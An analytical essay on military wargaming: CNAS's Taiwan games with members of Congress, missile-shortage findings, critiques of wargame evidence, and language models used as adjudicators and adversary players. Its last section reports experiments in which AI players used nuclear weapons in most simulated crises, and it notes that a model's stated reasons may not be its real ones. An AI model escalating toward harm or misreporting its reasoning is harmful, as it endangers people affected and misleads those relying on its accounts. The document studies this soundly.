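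CNAS's own sequel, *Over the Brink*, varied the military situation around the scripted Chinese strike. China was slightly ahead in one exercise, Spike the Ball, and slightly behind in the other, Cold Stop. CNAS (2024) reported that players across the exercises treated nuclear strikes on American allies as key strategic turning points, and it recommended further study of how the United States and its allies would coordinate.

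### Six days of war with members of Congress

On April 19, 2023, CNAS ran *Bad Blood* for members of the House select committee on China, which Gallagher chaired by then. As Blue, they had to defend the American homeland and Taiwan, uphold treaty commitments and weaken China's military. They were offered three military strategies and chose one that combined dispersed air, ground and undersea forces near Taiwan with bombers operating from distant bases. They also imposed sanctions on several Chinese state-owned banks.

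Red launched air and missile strikes on Taiwan and on American bases, then landed troops by sea and air. It sold its US government bonds to unsettle the markets and banned exports of consumer electronics to the United States. After three days, it had more than 30,000 troops on the island. In the second move, Blue increased the economic pressure, while Red continued the invasion and stopped exporting older types of chips and the explosive ingredients used in American weapons. Pettyjohn and colleagues give the following losses, which the models calculated for roughly a week of fighting:

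| | Blue (United States) | Red (China) |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | More than 90 lost | More than 150 lost |
| Submarines | 2 destroyed, 3 damaged | 15 lost |
| Aircraft carriers | 1 damaged | 1 lost |
| Other ships | 2 amphibious ships sunk | More than 100 surface ships lost |
| Bases and troops | More than 10 bases attacked | About 50,000 troops landed, more than 40,000 lost |

These numbers are less certain than they look. Weather, luck and mistakes would produce a wide range of results in a real war, and CNAS's deterministic combat models don't show how wide, so the table is best read as an illustration of scale.

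Neither team had won after six days. Pettyjohn, Wasser and Metrick considered this a good outcome for Blue compared with other exercises. They credited both the smart strategy that the members of Congress chose and the Pentagon investments that the designers had assumed. Most of Blue's forces survived the first strike because they were highly dispersed and well defended.

In its advice about bases, CNAS recommended investments that it had already given Blue in the game, and Blue did fairly well with them. But CNAS didn't run the game without them, so the results can't show how much difference they made. Without the investments, Blue might have lost many more aircraft, or its bombers and submarines, which delivered most of its firepower, might have done nearly as well. The case for better bases therefore has to rest on other research, some of which the three analysts cite.

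The munitions finding is stronger. Blue ran out of long-range anti-ship missiles in three days and would have used up its long-range land-attack missiles within ten to fourteen. The designers had assumed extra investment in munitions, so a Blue team with 2023 stocks would presumably have run out at least as fast. *Dangerous Straits* reported a similar pattern, with both sides using most of their best munitions in the early rounds. The three-day figure is less reliable because it depends on the assumed stocks, the number of missiles the models required to sink a ship, and Blue's strategy.

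Pettyjohn, Wasser and Metrick give two reasons for the missile shortage. China can send so many ships and aircraft that the United States needs large salvos to get through their defenses, instead of the "one missile per target" that the three writers associate with American practice since the Gulf War. Dispersal, their favored remedy for vulnerable bases, also makes the shortage harder to solve because every additional base needs its own stock of weapons.

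Blue also struggled to support Taiwan's defenders once Red was ashore. It lacked weapons suited to attacking large numbers of soldiers spread out across the island, and buying more anti-ship missiles would not solve this.

### Advice for the defense bill

CNAS gave the committee 20 recommendations for the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2024, the annual law that sets defense policy and authorizes spending. Fifteen of them ask for a study, report, briefing or set of options, which is sensible after only one run of a game. The fifteen include an assessment of how fast industry could build the new B-21 bomber, a study of submarine maintenance and a review of alternative ways to defend Guam.

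The other five requests are for more direct action. CNAS wanted Congress to use multi-year contracts as much as possible for Virginia-class attack submarines and to have the Navy buy spare parts for them in advance. It also wanted the Navy to develop ways of maintaining submarines away from their home ports. Finally, it asked Congress to add three missiles to an existing bulk-purchase program and to direct more of the Pentagon's Pacific spending toward dispersing forces and recovering from attacks.

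Any resulting provision would be hard to attribute to the game. The armed services committees write the defense bill, not the select committee, although Gallagher had a seat on both. The Pentagon was also already moving in the direction CNAS recommended. Its 2024 budget request continued a shift begun the year before toward larger purchases of long-range and anti-ship missiles, according to CNAS's *Production Is Deterrence* (2023). The administration had sent that request to Congress the month before the game. If those purchases ended up in the law, Congress might have approved them without the game.

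The games more plausibly affect the members themselves. Mark Gunzinger, an airpower analyst, said after *Dangerous Straits* that including legislators in wargames helps to "open some eyes". Gallagher argued after that game for more defense agreements in the region, because Blue had three treaty allies in the war and still struggled to get its forces where it needed them. He also warned that if China attacked while Congress was on break, it could take three weeks to convene and authorize military action. But a member who has watched Blue run out of missiles may come away more convinced than a single game justifies, particularly when the hosts have a list of proposals ready.

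Wasser's colleagues later held an exercise about drones for *Swarms over the Strait* (2024), the CNAS work on Taiwan that comes closest to covering autonomous weapons. But a person can fly a drone remotely and choose every target, so a game about piloted drones gives little evidence of how commanders would use weapons that select targets themselves.

### The munitions finding and the war with Iran

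The United States ran short of some missiles during its 2026 war with Iran. It fired more than 1,000 Tomahawks, a long-range cruise missile, according to CSIS's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*. The Pentagon had bought an average of 86 a year over the previous decade. At the recent production rate of fewer than 200 a year, replacing 1,000 would take more than five years. The manufacturer, Raytheon, aims to raise its capacity to more than 1,000 a year, and the Navy asked for 785 in its 2027 budget.

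Defensive missiles were also scarce. ABC News' *US stockpile of Patriot interceptors diminished by some 65%, think tank estimates* (2026) cited one think tank's estimate that the stock had fallen by that much since the war began on February 28. CBS News' *U.S. has used nearly all its stockpile of long-range missiles* (2026) cited sources who said in August that the military had used nearly all of its long-range missiles. By November, however, Park (2026) found in *Munition Inventories* that some stocks were in good shape, though a few were critically short.

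In a July interview on Bloomberg's *Open Interest*, Wasser discussed why the United States was prioritizing its own missile stockpiles and how China's industrial strength was changing the military balance. According to a summary on a CNAS page, Pettyjohn and Philip Sheers warned in October that if full-scale fighting with Iran resumed soon, the United States and its partners would run out of three major types of interceptor in days.

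The Iran war supports the general concern in *Bad Blood* that the United States can fire some missiles much faster than it can replace them. But it didn't test the game's most striking shortage, of anti-ship missiles for sinking an invasion fleet, because Iran had no such fleet. The war therefore can't confirm or refute that Blue's anti-ship missiles would last three days. The demand for interceptors also depended on what Iran fired, which is a poor guide to what China would fire.

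The war has more bearing on the game's assumptions. *Bad Blood* is set in 2027 and assumes that the Pentagon has already made its investments in munitions. CSIS expects that existing orders will not restore the Tomahawk stock even to its prewar level. The United States is likely to enter 2027 with fewer Tomahawks, at least, than it had before the war, although the game's designers had hoped it would be better supplied by then.

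Brookings' *Why lower munitions stocks won't undercut deterrence of China* (2026) argues that munitions shortages need rapid attention but are highly unlikely to cause deterrence between great powers to fail. Pettyjohn, Wasser and Metrick were more worried in 2023, writing that Beijing might decide it could win if the United States didn't get better weapons and bases. Their game couldn't test that claim, because the scenario had China preparing to invade before the players made their first decision.

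## What wargames can and cannot show, and what AI changes

In April 2023, within a week of running *Bad Blood* for Congress, Wasser urged the Pentagon to be cautious about relying on wargames alone to argue for a particular weapon or way of fighting (Gordon, 2023, *Pentagon Needs to Do Better Job of Tracking Wargames, Report Finds*). A government audit had just concluded that the department needed to keep better track of its wargames.

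Wasser called a wargame "a human-centric tool of analysis" and said that participants take different lessons from the same game. The argument is that a game records what particular people decided when they faced particular choices, and that other people, or the same people on another day, might have decided differently. A single run shows one possible future, so its results are only indicative, and Wasser therefore wanted analysts to pair them with other research.

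Before CNAS ran *Bad Blood*, Wasser said the exercise would give lawmakers ideas about which issues needed more thought or a hearing, according to CNAS (2023). Pettyjohn and colleagues firmly recommended only what other work also supported. That rule is sensible, but it limits what a game can contribute. The game adds little evidence for an insight that research already supports, though it may make the point more vivid, and CNAS can't firmly recommend anything based on an insight that no other research supports. As evidence, then, a single run is mostly useful for suggesting what to study next.

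Games are especially poor at producing numbers. War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* advises sponsors who want a number to use another method. In *Bad Blood*, Blue's anti-ship missiles lasted three days, and better models would improve that estimate much more than another group of players would.

Results are more convincing when they recur across wargames, because they don't depend on one team's choices. On *The Gaming Lab*, CNAS's page about the lab's work, Wasser says that major losses on all sides appear "across all the wargames". But designers often rely on similar data about weapons, so many games can share the same mistake.

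Analysts also need records of earlier games to tell a pattern from a fluke, so the audit's complaint about tracking matters for analysis as well as administration. ARI, a technology policy group, complains that the results of Pentagon games often go unrecorded or unshared, and that the insights stay with the few people who took part.

### What the players get out of it

Wasser is much more confident about what games do for their players. In the 2020 interview with Dougherty and colleagues, Wasser described a game as a "safe space for exploration". A commander can try an unfamiliar plan, lose an aircraft carrier and find out why without anyone getting hurt.

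In *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames*, Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar (2025) give a famous example from the US Naval War College, where all three work. Admiral Chester Nimitz said in a lecture there that the college's games had anticipated everything in the war with Japan except the kamikaze attacks. Nimitz was praising his hosts and may well have exaggerated. He explained that many people had played out the war in many different ways. That variety prepared officers more broadly than any single game could have.

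Games can also expose bad assumptions. Wasser told the Washington Institute in 2025 that American planners often assume ideal conditions and don't account for how adversaries behave or how long weapons will take to arrive. In a game, an opponent can exploit these oversights. But designers can also build ideal conditions into the game, which removes weaknesses that an opponent could otherwise exploit. They may have done this with Blue's investments in *Bad Blood*.

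Discussing the lab's planned game with Taiwanese players, Dougherty valued games for building a "shared mindset" between governments, which he considered critical to a united response to Chinese coercion. The choice of players matters because a Taiwanese official is much more likely than an American on the Green team to know what Taipei would object to.

Players learn less while they are disputing the scenario, but Wasser said they usually acknowledged by the end that the game had broadened their thinking. Some had faced a problem they hadn't known existed.

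Inkstick's *It’s Time to Rethink Our Wargames* treats players' resistance to a scenario as evidence. A scenario that makes players uncomfortable will probably make real commanders and policymakers uncomfortable too. The discomfort may also mean that the organizers invited the wrong people or left out a critical issue. In *Urban Outbreak 2019*, a Naval War College game, the organizers recorded that players became argumentative and even physically uncomfortable about parts of the scenario. Organizers who attribute all such resistance to unfamiliarity could miss a finding or a design flaw.

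### Can a game about war say how to prevent one?

Players may also object to a scenario because it really is implausible. Heath (2023), a defense researcher at RAND, thinks implausible scenarios are common in games about Taiwan. In *Wargames Can't Tell Us How to Deter a Chinese Attack on Taiwan*, he accepts that such games are useful for studying how forces would fight, but objects to using them to work out how to deter a war, control its escalation or end it.

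He argues that a general choosing targets mainly needs information about military forces, while a president deciding whether to go to war must also consider the economy, allies, domestic politics and the country's other interests. Designers can therefore simplify the politics in a game about targeting without doing much harm, but any factor they leave out of a game about whether to fight might have been the decisive one.

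Designers usually try to make their scenarios realistic by adding a crisis over Taiwan to the present world, which Heath considers a mistake. The United States and China are at peace for strong reasons, perhaps including trade and nuclear weapons, and a sudden crisis doesn't remove those reasons. The players therefore have to fight a war that both governments still have good reasons to avoid.

Heath would model the politics on earlier wars between great powers. In his scenario, the two countries would have been bitter enemies for years, with many disputes besides Taiwan. Other states would join in, and the war might spread around the world and last for months or years. Japan's present limits on using force might matter much less if its leaders thought the country's future was at stake. Heath also suggests running several versions of the game with slightly different assumptions.

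Wasser's approach conflicts with this advice. The lab deliberately combined military and political decisions in some games, while Heath thinks using one game for both is generally unhelpful and probably counterproductive. But some decisions, such as Red's attack on bases in Japan in *Dangerous Straits*, are both, and a game about only the fighting or only the diplomacy would miss the trade-off.

Heath's objection only slightly weakens the finding about missile shortages, which depends mainly on the number of targets and the size of the stocks. It weakens claims about what would deter Beijing much more. His remedy wouldn't fully solve that problem. Past wars show how leaders behaved after deterrence had failed. A designer who wanted to know what makes deterrence succeed would also have to study crises that ended peacefully. In addition, two great powers with large nuclear arsenals have never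 fought a full-scale war. Heath admits that even a much better game would be a crude imitation of what leaders might face.

### One game, 115 teams

Some researchers deal with the weakness of a single run by playing the same game many times. For *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) recruited 580 players in 115 teams, at sites including the Naval War College, Harvard, Norway and Argentina. They wanted to know how cyberattacks on the command systems leaders use to control and launch nuclear weapons would affect the risk of nuclear war.

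They tested three hypotheses. A country that feared losing control of its weapons might use them first. Uncertainty might make it more careful. A country that expected to disable its enemy's weapons might become overconfident and attack more aggressively.

Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of an invented country in a dispute with an equally powerful, nuclear-armed neighbor. In the first scenario, the neighbor stirs up an uprising in a border region and claims the territory. In the second, it invades and considers using nuclear weapons first. Teams chose from 16 actions, wrote a plan and explained their reasons in individual surveys.

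The researchers varied two things. Some teams had a way to hack the neighbor's nuclear command system, some learned that the neighbor could hack theirs, some had both, and some had neither. They assigned teams to these groups at random. No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, but the groups differed in other ways:

| Team's situation | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
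|---|---|---|
| Could hack the neighbor only | 41% | 21% |
| Could hack and be hacked | 38% | 11% |
| Could be hacked only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

Only about ten teams used nuclear weapons, and all of them could hack the neighbor. If that ability made no difference and the groups were about the same size, this would be roughly as unlikely as tossing ten heads in a row. Two runs, as in *Avoiding the Brink*, could not provide such strong evidence. The difference between 21 and 11 percent is much less certain because it depends on a few teams.

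Being vulnerable to hacking made many teams more cautious about nuclear weapons. But some teams gave lower-level commanders the authority to launch, or proposed automating the decision, so that a cyberattack couldn't stop them from retaliating. This could make an accidental nuclear war more likely.

Schneider and colleagues conclude that overconfidence in hacking was a greater danger than fear. Teams with the hacking tool played boldly, but this is only moderate evidence, because their instructions gave the tool a high probability of success, so relying on it was partly reasonable. The better evidence comes from teams without the tool. In the second scenario, a little over 30 percent of them included a cyberattack on the neighbor's nuclear command system in their plans, although their instructions said they had no access to it.

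To make the results of repeated games comparable, the researchers left out the opposing team and the adjudication, and gave every team the same second scenario whatever it had done in the first. By Wasser's definition, players have to live with the consequences of their choices, which these players did not have to do. The study therefore can't show how two sides provoke each other, as they did before the Guam strike in *Avoiding the Brink*. The invented countries also had equal forces, and the scenario left out allies, which matter a great deal in a war over Taiwan.

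The CSIS and MIT team, which played its nuclear game 15 times, compromised by keeping the opposing sides and accepting far fewer results.

### Who decides what happened

Experimental researchers tend to prefer fixed adjudication rules because they make runs easier to compare. *Applying wargames to real-world policies* (Oberholtzer, Doll and colleagues, 2019), a letter to *Science*, defended human adjudication against such rigid designs. Pettyjohn was one of its five signatories.

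Oberholtzer had also worked with Wasser on RAND's gray-zone card game, whose designers replaced inconsistent umpires with printed rules. These positions are compatible. The RAND designers wanted to compare familiar tactics, so consistency mattered. But when players try something the designers never thought of, no rule covers it, so a person has to decide what happens.

Compton and colleagues emphasize that players can question a human adjudicator. If an expert rules that a carrier survived a missile attack, players can ask why and perhaps change the expert's mind. Players are more likely to accept a computer's answer without question, a tendency known as automation bias. The answer may also look precise even though it depends on guesses about weapons that no one has used in a war. Over time, players may start trying to beat the software instead of the enemy.

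Human adjudicators can distort a game too. Goldblum and Reddie (2023), in *Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming*, warn that designers' rulings can bias or steer the outcome. According to PolicyEd, the Hoover Institution's education site, organizations have changed rules to influence results and leaked the results that helped their cause. Only the people in the room can challenge a ruling while it can still affect the game. Someone who reads the report months later may not know that the adjudicators made a questionable decision. Designers can publish their rules, as RAND's designers did, so that outsiders can check them.

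Before a game at the Naval War College, military and scientific experts agree on tables of odds for common engagements, which adjudicators consult during play. Compton and colleagues think computer models could help with these tables and with working out which sensors can detect which forces, since detection is mostly a question of physics.

Some military schools have gone further by using large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The Army War College had found that strict rules and slow adjudication produced mixed results in the classroom. In the 2026 academic year, a few of its seminars used language models to speed up adjudication and write detailed responses to students' moves, according to War Room (2026). The Army's staff college gave an AI assistant the scenario, military doctrine and probability tables for missiles, Small Wars Journal reports. The stakes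 are fairly low in a classroom, where an instructor can turn a strange ruling into a discussion, but in a game meant to inform a budget, the same ruling could end up among its findings.

NATO's Joint Warfare Centre reports in *From Strategy to Code* (2025) that it tried AI in every part of a wargame at once in November 2025. That may be a good way to find practical problems, but makes it hard to tell which use of AI helped.

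### When a machine plays Red

In *Bad Blood*, Wasser and Andrew Metrick played Beijing against members of the House select committee on China. In July 2026, members of that committee and the homeland security committee took part in another game about China, run by CSIS, in which an AI agent played the adversary. The players had to deal with AI-enabled cyberattacks on American infrastructure in a world where China had AI as capable as Anthropic's Mythos. The agent's makers had trained it on public information about both countries, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026).

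CSIS's *Red Kraken* reports that the designers thought the agent imitated Beijing well. *Playing the Adversary* (2026), from George Mason University's National Security Institute, describes a similar test, in which an off-the-shelf AI system played Russia against NATO defense attachés in an Arctic crisis. The AI pursued a coherent strategy of economic pressure and deniable attacks. It was weaker at representing Russia's strategic culture, the psychology of its leaders and the friction between its institutions.

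Those weaknesses matter because an adversary's leaders may not act coherently. The test also relied on experts to judge whether behavior was realistic. They can catch obvious mistakes, but they would probably give good marks to an AI that merely repeats what Western experts already believe about Russia. Human Red teams in Washington have the same problem, but after *Bad Blood*, members of Congress could at least ask Wasser and Metrick why they had made a decision. The reasons a language model gives may not be the real ones.

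Wasser complained to Michaels and Gómez in 2024 that digital games take away some of the human decision-making, referring to wargaming software in general. Wasser doesn't seem to have said publicly since then whether language models should play or adjudicate. The objection is strongest against games in which AI plays every side, because they leave no human decisions to study.

Panda and Reddie (2026) make that case in detail in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*. They discuss an experiment by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, who matched three leading language models against each other in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one model used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. Panda and Reddie argue that such games provide data about language models but very little about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis.

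They suspect the models escalate because of the text they were trained on. The classic books on nuclear strategy are full of threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. Much less has been written about accepting defeat or ending a nuclear war early. Panda and Reddie would rather use AI to draft scenarios, help human players think through an enemy's responses and search the notes afterwards for patterns.

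League and Dawson (2026), analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, got a different result with their own AI players in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*. They put two nuclear-armed countries with an old border dispute into a military crisis. In the first version, the AI players set their own goals and avoided war, though they carried out nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave one country, Red, new tactical nuclear weapons. The players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third version, Red had an explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

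This suggests that the goal caused the escalation, but League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they can't be sure. Payne's models had specified goals and chose from a menu of actions, while League and Dawson's began without set goals and could propose any move. Either difference might explain why the first two versions of their game stayed peaceful.

Their result is a useful warning for human games too. Designers routinely assign teams their goals, as CNAS did in the semiconductor game. If Red's instructions leave little room for compromise, its aggression may reflect those instructions more than how China would behave.

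League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs with one unchanging model to separate the possible causes. They would vary whether the players get a goal and whether the players choose from a menu, much as Schneider and colleagues varied the two hacking conditions. AI makes this practical because it can play hundreds of games in hours. But repetition can't remove a bias the model has in every game. League and Dawson compare it to a butcher's thumb on the scale, which will still be there if you weigh the steak a hundred times. In their Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever else had happened, apparently because the model was reproducing real history.

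They disagree with Panda and Reddie about whether such games are worthwhile. They argue that if governments start taking advice from AI, how AI makes decisions is a proper subject for wargames. This is a good reason to study AI players, particularly teams of people and AI, but it doesn't make an AI player a reliable substitute for a Chinese general.

The Gaming Lab doesn't appear to have published a game with AI as its main subject, although MITRE's biography of Wasser lists the use of AI and autonomy in military operations as a research interest. Human players can explore the topic, as CSIS showed with the crisis games it ran in early 2023 for *Algorithmic Stability*. The players had at least ten years of national security experience, and CSIS varied how much they knew about a nuclear rival's use of AI.
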